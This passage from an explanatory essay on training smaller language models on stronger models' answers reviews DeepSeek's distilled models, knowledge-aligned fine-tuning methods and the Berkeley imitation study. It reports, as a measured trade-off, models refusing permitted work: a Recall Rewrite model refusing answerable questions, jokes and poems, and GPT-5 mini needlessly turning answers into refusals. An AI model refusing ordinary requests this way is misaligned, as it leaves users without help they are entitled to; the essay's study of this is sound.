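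DeepSeek then fine-tuned six open models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family on this data, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. It trained them for two or three passes through the examples and did no reinforcement learning afterwards. The table shows their scores alongside those of R1, OpenAI's GPT-4o and a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning. AIME is a mathematics competition for American high-school students, and MATH-500 contains 500 mathematics problems. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains problems from programming contests. All scores are percentages of correct answers.

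| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 8B, distilled | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
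| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| R1 (the teacher's final version) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

DeepSeek doesn't give the students' scores before this training, so the exact gains are unknown. It says only that the students outperformed the existing instruction-tuned versions of the same models. The closest comparison in *DeepSeek-R1* is an older 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, which scored 7.9% on AIME 2024, while the distilled 7B model scored 55.5%. The newer base model explains some of that difference, but probably not all of it.

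Memorised answers are also an unlikely explanation. DeepSeek took its mathematics training problems only from competitions held before 2023, and removed text that overlapped with the test questions, though it acknowledges that reworded versions could have remained. The 2024 AIME had only 30 problems, so small differences in scores mean little. The 32B model's lead over the 70B model on it is less than one problem.

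The students also scored higher when DeepSeek took the most common answer from 64 attempts at each AIME problem. The 8B model rose from 50.4% to 80.0%, and the 1.5B model from 28.9% to 52.7%. These students had evidently learned methods that often led to the right answer, though they did not carry them out reliably. Voting would not help a student that guessed birthdays at random, because every date would be equally likely to win.

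The scores are what we would expect if a small student could learn a teacher's procedures more easily than its facts. The 7B model solved nearly six times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o, but did no better on GPQA Diamond, where knowledge of biology, chemistry and physics matters more. The 1.5B model also beat GPT-4o easily on AIME but scored only 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing among the four options would give 25%. Without scores from before the training, we can't tell how much of this pattern distillation caused.

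All six students were trained on the same data, 22% of which was general examples, including some factual questions. The 1.5B model must have stored fewer of the facts in those answers than the 70B model did. Yet none of the tests DeepSeek reports for the students measures recall of isolated facts or abstention. The distilled models are therefore strong evidence that copying can improve reasoning, but they don't test the critics' claim about hallucination. Later work has examined factual errors in reasoning models.

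### Copying compared with reinforcement learning

Goldberg's remedy for the critics' problem was to let a model learn from its own attempts. DeepSeek tried this by training the same 32B Qwen base model with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. If each step used 512 attempts, as DeepSeek's settings indicate, the model wrote more than five million solutions. It still scored 25.6 points lower on AIME than the distilled version, and lower on every other test in the table.

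A weak model trained with reinforcement learning may rarely solve hard problems and so gets little useful feedback, while a distilled student receives complete, correct solutions from the start. In DeepSeek's early reinforcement learning experiments with smaller models, a 7B model and a 16B model tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer, and their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. A later experiment with a 7B Qwen mathematics model did better, reaching 22.3%, but this was still far below the 55.5% of the distilled 7B model, though the distilled model had a newer base.

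Reinforcement learning brought the 32B base model to 47.0% on AIME without showing it any of R1's solutions, so much of the distilled model's ability was either already present in the base model or something it could learn without a teacher. The model trained on R1's solutions scored 25.6 points higher, but a longer or better-designed run of reinforcement learning might have narrowed that gap, so some of the extra gain may not have required a teacher.

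DeepSeek concludes that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. It also expected reinforcement learning after distillation to improve its student models substantially. The OLMo 3 team later combined distillation with reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on nearly three times as many examples as DeepSeek. However, they found that a further round of copying lowered performance.

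### Who makes the case in 2026

In September 2026, Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, proposed that smaller US laboratories should be free to distil the leading American models to build open ones (Slashdot, *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?*, 2026). At the time, US security agencies and several AI companies were calling for action against Chinese developers who distilled these models without permission.

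Tan wants users to have more non-Chinese open models to choose from. He argues that AI companies go too far when they dictate what customers may do with answers they have paid for, especially since those companies trained on other people's work without asking. He most fears that a single company will control the most powerful AI. He does not defend the use of stolen accounts. He also accepts that the leading companies must be able to charge enough to stay in business, and he called balancing these concerns "a tightrope".

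The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital makes a related argument in *America's Open-Model Paradox*, which says that some of the ability of leading Western models already reaches Western developers through the Chinese models they build on. Tan and Sequoia are mainly concerned with access and competition, and both assume that a model can acquire useful abilities by copying a stronger one.

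## The argument for fitting the training answers to what the student knows

Some researchers agree with the critics that copying a better-informed teacher can teach a student to guess, and with the defenders that good written answers are an efficient way to teach a model how to respond. They therefore keep SFT but edit the training answers to state only what the base model already knows. Becker and colleagues call this knowledge-aligned fine-tuning.

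Editing the training answers could help the student in the birthday example that knew half the dates and guessed the rest. Suppose developers question the student first, keep the dates it can recall and replace every other answer with "I don't know". A student that imitates these answers as well as possible will give the dates it knows and abstain on the others, provided it can tell the two apart. If the developers instead delete the questions the student can't answer, training no longer rewards guessing, but it doesn't show the student how to abstain. How the student then responds to an unfamiliar name depends on how it generalises.

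### Early versions at Meta and Microsoft

Meta adopted the principle for its Llama 3 models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), training after pre-training should make a model "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. The developers took passages from the pre-training data and had Llama 3 write a factual question about each one. They sampled several answers to each question from Llama 3, then had it score each answer for informativeness and for correctness against the passage. When the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal to use as training data. The informativeness score helps to separate confident mistakes from vague answers, which do less harm.

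This procedure can't correct errors the model learned from the pre-training text, because the judge uses that text as the standard for correctness. Meta therefore added a limited set of labelled examples on sensitive topics where the text was often contradictory or wrong.

Microsoft did something similar for phi-4, a small open model whose teacher was GPT-4o. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) says that without this training the model would almost never admit ignorance. It would invent a plausible answer when asked to name the 297th highest-ranked tennis player. Microsoft ran phi-4 several times on each of a set of trivia questions to estimate how often it was right. GPT-4o then wrote a correct answer, a refusal, and an unanswerable variant of the question. One variant replaced Amelia Earhart with an invented Edgar Greenwood in a question about crossing the Atlantic.

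For SFT, the developers used the correct answer for questions phi-4 usually got right, and a refusal for those it usually got wrong and for every impossible question. In the preference pairs for DPO, they ranked the correct answer above the refusal if phi-4 sometimes answered the question correctly, and the refusal above the wrong answer if it sometimes answered wrongly. Questions with mixed results therefore produced the ranking Goldberg had asked for, with abstention below a correct answer and above a wrong one.

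The training made phi-4 attempt fewer questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts on which models of its size get only 5–10% right. But its score fell from 3.7 after SFT to 3.0 at the end of training. The developers explain this with a hypothetical model that answers every question and gets 6% right. If training changes its results to 3% correct, 3% wrong and 94% refused, it makes about one-thirtieth as many errors, but its score drops from 6% to 5.6% because the score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempts that are correct. Even after the training, phi-4 sometimes made up a biography when a user asked who someone was and gave a plausible but invented name.

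Meta and Microsoft added new questions and refusals to their training data. But long answers on other subjects may still mix facts the student model knows with facts it doesn't, and several research groups have tried to edit those answers.

### Training on the model's own answers

The simplest way to avoid training a model on facts it doesn't know is to have the base model write the training answers. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) adopted this method in *FLAME* after an experiment with Meta's Llama 2 7B. They measured accuracy with FActScore, which splits an answer into single claims and calculates the percentage that a reference source supports. The base model scored 39.1 when it wrote biographies from memory and 55.4 when a search tool supplied relevant passages. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on biographies it had written from memory and another on biographies written with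 the search tool, with each set covering 500 people.

The copy with the better training answers did slightly worse on biographies of other people, scoring 35.7 against 37.9. It made about two more false claims per biography and almost the same number of correct ones. The gap was far larger in preference training. The score fell to 23.5 when biographies written with the search tool were preferred over those written from memory. It rose to 41.6 when both biographies came from the model's memory and the one with the higher FActScore was preferred.

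Fine-tuning a general assistant is more complicated, because a model's own answers may be poor examples of how to follow instructions. Lin and colleagues therefore had a model sort 3,200 prompts into those that needed facts and those that didn't. They kept the human-written answers for prompts that didn't need facts, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. For factual prompts, such as a request for a history of coffee, they showed the base model five similar prompts with human answers, then sampled ten of its own answers to use as training data.

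With Llama 2 70B, this raised the biography score from 44.7 to 49.5. False claims per biography fell from 26.8 to 19.5, and correct ones from 21.1 to 19.9. The score rose less on a second set of factual prompts, from 38.6 to 41.4, and barely changed on a third, from 54.4 to 54.2. On general instructions, a judge preferred the new model's answers to the standard model's in 51.2% of comparisons, so the two followed instructions about equally well. Without sorting the prompts, the judge preferred the new model only 47.6% of the time.

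But base models also guess, and training on those guesses may reinforce the habit the method is supposed to prevent.

### Removing uncertain or unsupported claims

Another approach keeps the supplied answer but removes the claims the model seems unsure of. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) did this in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, using a method now called UNIT-cut. They had GPT-4o split human-written answers into claims, then used the token probabilities of the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, to estimate its uncertainty about each one. They discarded the most uncertain quarter and had GPT-4o join the rest into a new answer.

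Increasing the amount of original answers used in training from 10% to 100% of the set lowered the share of true claims in the model's biographies from 56.5% to 50.2%. Training on more of the trimmed answers made the model more truthful, but a judge told to ignore truthfulness found its answers less helpful. Adding LIMA's examples made the answers more helpful but less truthful. In biographies from a model trained only on LIMA, 44.4% of claims were true. LIMA's small size evidently did not prevent this problem, perhaps because its long, detailed answers encourage a student to write more than it knows.

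However, token probabilities are a rough guide to what a model knows. They depend on how a claim is worded and where it appears, and a model can assign high probability to a false claim. Wu and colleagues also trained models to keep the full answer and list the doubtful claims at the end. The lists separated true claims from false ones with 50% to 55% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Even with the best cut-off, their uncertainty measure reached only about 62%. The cut-off of one quarter is also arbitrary, since a model that knew 95% of the claims would lose as many claims as one that knew half of them.

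Becker and colleagues tried to improve on both approaches. Their first method, Evidence Rewrite, begins like FLAME, with an answer from the base model. They ask the model to expand the answer, split it into claims and look for supporting passages in Wikipedia. GPT-4o mini then writes a new answer from the supported claims alone, or a refusal if too little is left. A claim must therefore come from the base model and be true. This excludes false beliefs and wrong guesses, but it keeps lucky guesses that Wikipedia supports and loses anything the base model knew but left out of its answer.

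### One answer through Recall Rewrite

Their other method, Recall Rewrite, starts from the supplied answer and uses the repeated questioning they developed to test whether a model knows a claim. In one of their examples, a short answer describes dark matter as a hypothetical form of matter that does not interact with the electromagnetic field, and adds that it may make up about 85% of the matter in the known universe.

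1. A stronger model, GPT-5 mini, splits the answer into claims and sets aside any that need no stored knowledge. Eight claims remain, including some that the answer only implies.
2. It writes five questions about each claim, which makes 40. One of them asks what percentage of the matter in the universe is dark matter.
3. The base model, Qwen3 4B, answers each question twice, which makes 80 samples.
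4. GPT-5 mini compares each reply with the claim. Seven of the eight claims get at least eight supporting replies out of ten. The 85% figure gets none, because all ten replies give 27%.
5. GPT-5 mini rewrites the answer without the unknown claim. Here it deletes the sentence with the percentage and leaves the description as it was.

The deleted figure was correct. Dark matter makes up about 27% of everything in the universe, including dark energy, and about 85% of the matter. One of the base model's replies gives ordinary matter as about 5%, which makes dark matter 27/32, or about 84%, of all matter. The model had the numbers needed to work out the claim but did not produce it in that form, so calling the claim "unknown" is a little too strong.

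Other decisions are harder to defend. One answer stated that Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596. The questions asked for both the city and the year, and nine of the ten replies gave the right year, but three named the wrong city. The claim was removed, even though a nearly identical one, tested with clearer questions, was kept. About a fifth of all removed claims had no replies that contradicted them, but too few that clearly supported them.

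Most answers changed little. The typical rewritten answer kept 97% of its original length, and over a third of the answers that weren't turned into refusals lost no claims. But GPT-5 mini turned 302 of the 3,467 answers into refusals, some of them by mistake. In seven cases it refused even though it had removed nothing from the answer. Nearly a third of the refusals replaced answers that contained code. One of these answers had a working program for generating a number sequence, and GPT-5 mini replaced it with a refusal because of one disputed claim about how to number the terms.

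Checking the whole dataset took about 400,000 replies from the base model and $44 in fees for GPT-5 mini, or 1.3 cents per answer, which is close to what Taori and colleagues paid for each Alpaca record. At the same rate, the 939,344 prompts used for Tülu 3 would cost about $12,000 and need more than 100 million replies. Long reasoning traces would cost more, and Becker and colleagues expect it to be harder to write good questions for answers that combine many facts and steps. DeepSeek could train six models on one set of answers, but this work has to be repeated for every student because a set that fits one base model may not fit another.

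### Changing the training objective

Instead of editing the answers, developers can change how strongly the student learns from them. Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, a study from Tencent published in April 2026, took prompts from real users and answers from DeepSeek-V3, so their experiment is a direct case of training on a stronger model's answers. They mark the tokens that state facts and give each sentence a risk score r between 0 and 1, where 1 means that its facts have little support. A sentence that relies on a riskier one inherits the higher score. They then add a penalty to the usual SFT loss. For a factual token to which the student gives probability p, it is

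−r log(1 − p).

The penalty grows as the student becomes more confident, so the student still learns the answer but with less certainty. It applies only if the token is the student's first choice and would remain so after the intended reduction. Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the next-best token 0.05. With a risk of 0.5, the method would reduce 0.9 to 0.45 and raise the next-best token to 0.275, so the penalty applies. With a risk of 0.8, the next-best token would overtake the first, so the method applies no penalty. This rule stops the training from promoting another, possibly false, answer, but it also means that facts with the highest risk get no penalty.

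Xu and colleagues report better results on factual tests with several base models, while general ability stayed competitive. A small penalty worked best, since a larger one reduced general ability more. Two features of the study limit its value as evidence about knowledge mismatch. The risk score measures how well supported a statement is, not whether the student knows it. The factual question tests also gave the model five relevant passages, so a good score depends partly on using those passages, not only on recognizing what it doesn't know.

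### How the methods compare

Becker and colleagues published the most direct comparison in August 2026. They trained the base version of Qwen3 4B on the same 3,468 prompts with standard SFT and with each of the four data-editing methods. Volunteers, not a stronger model, wrote the original answers. Each model then wrote 500 biographies, as well as short descriptions of 500 other subjects from a test called WildHalu, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. The table gives the percentage of checkable claims that the evidence supported, the total number of supported claims, and the number of refusals. The last row is for Alibaba's finished version of the model.

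| Training | Biographies: supported | Number | Refusals | WildHalu: supported | Number | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 | 76.6% | 8,059 | 2 |
| FLAME | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 | 73.0% | 7,882 | 6 |
| UNIT-cut | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 | 81.2% | 8,111 | 0 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 | 80.1% | 7,842 | 1 |
| Recall Rewrite | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 | 84.2% | 6,157 | 55 |
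| Qwen 3 Instruct | 60.5% | 6,100 | 243 | 85.9% | 8,722 | 85 |

Recall Rewrite produced the most accurate biographies of the methods tested, but it wrote only about half as many as standard SFT and gave users about half as many supported claims. The percentages imply that false claims fell from about 9,000 under standard SFT to about 2,000 under Recall Rewrite, so users saw nearly three fewer false claims for every supported claim they lost.

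About 12 of the 20 percentage points of improvement came from Recall Rewrite's refusals on the harder names, and about 8 came from better answers. Standard SFT was more accurate on the 248 people for whom Recall Rewrite gave an answer than it was overall. For those 248, standard SFT averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims (49% true), while Recall Rewrite averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false claims (56% true).

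The refusals were mostly well chosen. Recall Rewrite refused to describe 248 people whom the standard SFT model described, and for 224 of them, fewer than 40% of the standard model's claims were true. For example, the standard model described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had competed at Eurovision. Only one refusal, for Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, the president of Brazil, replaced a mostly correct biography. Recall Rewrite made more unnecessary refusals on WildHalu, including one about the drug Lovenox, on which all 21 of the standard model's claims were right. When Recall Rewrite did guess, it was no more reliable than the standard model. It gave the Pokémon Glaceon wings, which it doesn't have, and made 15 false claims about it, while the standard model made four.

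Becker and colleagues use a version of FActScore that counts every refusal as fully supported, which makes the gain look even larger. On biographies, the score rose from 34.1 with standard SFT to 76.4 with Recall Rewrite. The 252 refusals contribute 50.4 of the 76.4 points.

UNIT-cut looks better when we consider the number of supported claims. It removed nearly 3,000 false claims from the biographies and lost only 18 supported ones. Much of Recall Rewrite's lead over it seems to come from the refusals in the training data. When Becker and colleagues limited these to 100 instead of 302, the model refused only 66 biographies, and 43.9% of its claims were supported, slightly less than with UNIT-cut. The headline result combines two separate changes, trimming unknown claims and teaching the model to abstain.

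### Why FLAME failed here

FLAME improved biographies by 4.8 points in the original study but lowered the share of supported claims by 2 points in this one. The most obvious difference is the size of the base model. Lin and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model for their main result. When shown a few examples, the base model wrote biographies that scored 53.1, well above the 44.7 it scored after standard SFT. Qwen3 4B has fewer than a tenth as many parameters and much less knowledge of obscure people, so its own answers probably contained many more guesses.

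The results for Evidence Rewrite support this explanation. Without the step that expands the answer, it is essentially FLAME with the unsupported claims removed, and it scored 37.8% on biographies, compared with 34.0% for FLAME. The expansion step added another 4.5 points. The two studies also used different base models, settings and fact-checking tools, so model size may not be the whole explanation. Still, the comparison suggests that small models, which most need help, are the least suited to training on their own answers.

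### Changing only the share of known facts

Comparing the methods can't prove that unknown facts cause errors, because each method also changes the length and style of the answers. Becker and colleagues therefore trained three more models on the same 1,777 prompts with answers and 302 prompts with refusals. They kept every claim that needed no stored knowledge and varied how many of the remaining claims the base model knew.

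| Known claims in training | Claims per training answer | Biographies: supported | Number | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
| 50% | 13.8 | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| 0% | 12.6 | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, yet the one trained only on known facts refused 214 biographies and the one trained only on unknown facts refused four. We would expect this from the birthday example. If a student can recall every fact it is trained to state, its ignorance predicts when it should refuse, but this stops being true once it is also trained to state facts it doesn't know. The result strongly supports the view that training on unknown facts teaches a model to answer when it shouldn't.

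However, more unknown facts didn't always mean more errors. Going from half unknown to entirely unknown made almost no difference on biographies or on WildHalu, where the supported share was 84.7%, 78.7% and 79.0% as the proportion of unknown facts rose. On biographies, the model trained only on unknown facts did slightly better than standard SFT, at 39.1% against 36.0%, although about four-fifths of the knowledge claims in the standard data were known. The unknown-only model's training answers were shorter and included refusals, which may explain the difference. The experiment covers one base model and one dataset, and answer length varied along with the share of known claims.

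### What the student gives up

A model that refuses more often will refuse more of the questions it can't answer, even if it hasn't become better at recognising them. UnknownBench tests for this by mixing answerable questions with an equal number of unanswerable ones, which contain a false premise or refer to something invented. The table compares standard SFT with Recall Rewrite. The refusal rates for answerable questions are calculated from the precision and recall that Becker and colleagues report.

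| Type of unanswerable question | Unanswerable questions refused | Answerable questions refused | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | 56.6% → 64.1% | 11.5% → 22.5% | 72.6% → 70.8% |
| Invented concept | 43.9% → 66.3% | 11.7% → 26.6% | 66.1% → 69.9% |
| Real question with a noun replaced | 50.7% → 79.1% | 24.2% → 47.3% | 63.3% → 65.9% |

Recall Rewrite refused many more of the impossible questions, but it also refused roughly twice as many answerable ones. Overall accuracy rose by a few points on two sets and fell on the third. Most of the change came from refusing more readily, and the ability to tell the two kinds of question apart improved modestly at best. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a false answer is for the user than a needless refusal.

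Other abilities changed little. The average over four general tests was 69.8 with standard SFT and 68.9 with Recall Rewrite. The school mathematics score fell from 83.6% to 81.3%, which Becker and colleagues attribute to chance because none of the wrong answers was a refusal. The score for following checkable instructions fell from 57.5% to 54.3%, entirely because the model refused 30 of the 541 prompts. Most of these were requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing that need no facts. The training data contained similar mistaken refusals, including a refusal to tell a funny joke, so better editing could probably recover most of the loss.

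Training the same base model on the Tülu 3 mixture, a much larger set of ordinary data, raised its average on the general tests to 74.2 but did not solve the factual problem, since only 34.4% of the claims in its biographies were supported. Alibaba's finished model is a stronger competitor to knowledge-aligned fine-tuning, because it refused almost as many biographies as the Recall Rewrite model but gave more than twice as many supported claims. Alibaba has not released the data or the intermediate versions, so we can't tell which part of its training produced this result. Recall Rewrite also helped a second base model, OLMo 3 7B, raising the share of supported claims in its biographies from 37.3% to 47.3%, though the official OLMo 3 model did better after its later training stages.

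### Teaching the missing facts first

Developers could also remove the mismatch by leaving the answers unchanged and teaching the student the missing facts before SFT, through continued pre-training on texts that state them. Becker and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yujian Liu and others that takes this approach. They consider continued pre-training better suited to adding knowledge than SFT, because a model usually has to be trained on a fact many times to learn it reliably and the SFT stage is relatively short.

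The amount of text need not be large. Becker and colleagues found 8,199 unknown claims in their dataset. Writing 100 different 50-token passages on each claim would produce about 41 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the trillions in an ordinary pre-training run. Covering millions of teacher answers would be a much bigger task, but the teacher could write the passages too.

Lin and colleagues' experiment with the search tool gives a rough measure of how much missing facts matter, although they supplied the facts in the prompt rather than through training. With relevant passages to read, Llama 2 7B made 18.6 correct and 15.9 false claims per biography, compared with 14.4 and 22.0 from memory. The tool helped when it supplied facts about the person the model was writing about, but did slight harm when it supplied training answers about other people. For those answers to help instead, continued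 pre-training would have to teach the student those people's details before it had to state them.

Even then, the student would have learned only the facts in its training answers and would have had no practice admitting ignorance about anything else.

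## Whether imitation passes on ability or only style

A student model that learns only how a well-informed answer sounds becomes more convincing but no more reliable, whereas learning its teacher's methods as well may be worth some factual errors. Vicuna's high scores from GPT-4 could not show which of these had happened. In 2023, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, measured style and ability separately and found that models imitating ChatGPT had picked up its style and little else.

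### The Berkeley experiments

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two sizes of LLaMA (7 billion and 13 billion) on ChatGPT's answers. They varied the amount of training text from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" tests two kinds of imitation. Broad imitation used ChatGPT answers on many subjects, gathered from public sources, including about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online. Targeted imitation used material that ChatGPT wrote for a single task. One set contained 6,000 questions and answers like those in Natural Questions, a test of facts about Wikipedia subjects. The other contained summaries of 200,000 passages.

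About 70 crowd workers compared the broad imitation models with ChatGPT on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. They rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern but favoured ChatGPT slightly more. The prompts excluded coding because crowd workers could not review those answers reliably.

On tests with known correct answers, however, broad imitation did not improve the students' scores in general knowledge, factual recall, programming or school mathematics, and adding more ChatGPT text did not help. The table gives the results for the two tasks on which the group also tried targeted imitation. The first column is the percentage of correct answers, and the second measures how many words a summary of a news story shares with a reference summary.

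| Model and training | Natural Questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, no imitation | 17 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA 7B, broad | 10 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA 7B, targeted | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA 13B, no imitation | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA 13B, broad | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA 13B, targeted | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | 39.9 |

Broad imitation lowered the 13B model's factual score from 20 to 15, while targeted imitation raised it to 27, closing nearly two-thirds of the gap to ChatGPT. The 6,000 targeted examples probably did not contain most of the facts in the test, so much of the gain probably came from learning to retrieve facts LLaMA already had and to state them in the short form the test requires.

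Natural Questions gives credit only for an exact match, so a model that has learned to answer conversationally may get no credit for a sentence that contains the right name. Gudibande and colleagues suspected this kind of conflict between conversational training data and the tests. The fall from 20 to 15 therefore does not prove that the model lost facts. ChatGPT's score of 31 may understate its knowledge for the same reason.

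The summarization results are evidence against the harshest reading of the study, that imitation passes on only style. Broad imitation raised the 7B model's summarization score by 6.6 points, compared with 7.1 for targeted imitation. For the 13B model, broad imitation produced a little over half the gain from targeted imitation. The passage to be summarized is in the prompt, so the student doesn't need stored facts to write a good summary. Part of the gain may still come from style, since the summaries of a student that has learned ChatGPT's phrasing will probably share more words with the reference.

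### How style misled the raters

To find out why the crowd workers were so impressed, Gudibande and colleagues compared the form of the students' answers with ChatGPT's. As an upper limit on similarity, they compared two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt.

| Measure | LLaMA | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
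| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The share of the student models' answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 99% with the first 20 million tokens and then stayed there, while their use of lists took longer to develop. By the end, their answers resembled ChatGPT's in form almost as closely as a second answer from ChatGPT did.

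In one of the group's examples, ChatGPT and the imitation model were asked how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an early form of reinforcement learning. REINFORCE adjusts a model according to the total reward from each attempt, which varies a lot by luck. Actor-critic methods add a second network, the critic, which estimates how good a situation is and makes the adjustments less noisy. ChatGPT explained this mostly correctly. The imitation model also wrote an overview, a numbered list and a closing summary, but it stated that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when basic REINFORCE has no critic. A crowd worker who had never studied the subject would have had no reason to prefer ChatGPT's answer.

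### What the group conceded

Gudibande and colleagues found some benefits to imitation. Their student models followed instructions far better than the base models and produced less toxic text, having copied ChatGPT's caution along with its tone. They concluded that a developer with a strong base model could use imitation to avoid paying people for training answers. If two companies had equally good base models, either could easily copy the behaviour of the other's assistant.

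"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" argues that open developers should not expect to catch up with ChatGPT by training a weaker base model to imitate it. Larger base models improved the scores steadily and more imitation data did not, so the paper advises open developers to work on better base models.

They also named three things that could change their conclusions. ChatGPT's training data might have included some of the test questions, which would make the gap look larger than it is. They used the teacher only to supply answers for SFT, but it could also have helped with reinforcement learning, for example by judging the student's attempts. And they collected their data by simple methods, without selecting examples to match what the student most needed to learn.

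"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" sides with Schulman, Gao and Goldberg in its discussion, and suggests that developers might even want to avoid imitating better models. Its experiments don't test that advice, because an accuracy score can't show whether the model guesses more. Targeted imitation also copied facts from a better-informed teacher and raised the number of correct answers.

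### Why reasoning traces carry more

The Berkeley group thought that matching ChatGPT broadly would take a very large and varied dataset, much closer in size to pre-training data. Imitation datasets have since grown about a thousandfold. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, part of an online course on post-training, gives approximate sizes of 10 million tokens for Alpaca, 500 million for Tülu 3 and 10 billion for OpenThoughts 3, a public collection of reasoning traces from 2025.

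Most of that growth is in the length of the answers. OpenThoughts 3 has about 23 times as many prompts as Alpaca, but its examples average roughly 8,300 tokens, compared with about 190. Even the largest sets are still small compared with pre-training data. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a February 2026 Interconnects article by Nathan Lambert, who also worked on Tülu 3, reports that OLMo 3's SFT data came to 20 billion tokens. Its pre-training used about 300 times as many. Imitation data has not reached the scale the Berkeley group had in mind, but a typical example now includes the reasoning behind the answer, which ChatGPT's answers in 2023 mostly left out.

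The longer examples add intermediate steps for the student to learn from. If a teacher answers 17 × 24 with only 408, the student has to get from the question to the product in one step, and there are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers to learn this way. If the teacher instead writes that 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, and 340 + 68 = 408, the student practises three smaller operations that it probably already knows, and training corrects it on each one.

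Reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer gives much less detailed feedback. *On-Policy Distillation*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the example of a student model that answers "21" to an arithmetic problem and learns only that 21 is wrong. The reward does not show whether the student mixed up the order of operations or made an arithmetic error.

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a statement on the safety risks of copying its models. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI trained students for coding and defensive security work. After SFT and a small amount of reinforcement learning, students that learned from exact reasoning traces outperformed those that learned from high-level summaries.

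The result supports the view that the individual steps matter, since a summary would normally keep the main idea and the conclusion. It also fits the Berkeley finding that targeted imitation works, because the training concentrated on particular kinds of work. However, exact traces are longer than summaries, so the two groups of students probably trained on different amounts of text as well as different content. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in concluding that its traces are valuable.

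### When the teacher is too far ahead

In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that whether a better teacher with longer traces produces a better student depends on the student's size. They fine-tuned ten models on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems and averaged each model's scores on five mathematics tests.

The first comparison used two teachers of equal size. One wrote long traces, with checks and changes of direction, and the other wrote short, direct solutions. The second comparison used a 72-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter teacher from the same family. The table gives the average scores for six of the ten students.

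| Student | Long traces | Short solutions | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |

Training on long traces instead of short solutions raised the 32B student's average score by 13.7 points but lowered the 1.5B student's by about 7. The smallest student also learned more from the 3B teacher than from the 72B one. Gaps of less than a point mean little, because a single problem on AIME, one of the five tests, changes the average by about 0.7 points.

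Li and colleagues suspect that small student models lack the background knowledge to follow a strong teacher's reasoning. Training on long traces hurt a 1.5B model specialised in mathematics much less than a general model of the same size, which supports this explanation. If it is right, knowledge mismatch can interfere with learning methods as well as facts.

The amount of training data probably matters too. DeepSeek's 1.5B student, which began as a mathematics model and was trained on about 800,000 examples, became good at competition problems by copying long traces. Li and colleagues also found an easier remedy, which was to mix one part long traces with four parts short solutions. The 3B student trained on this mix scored 45.9, better than with either kind alone.

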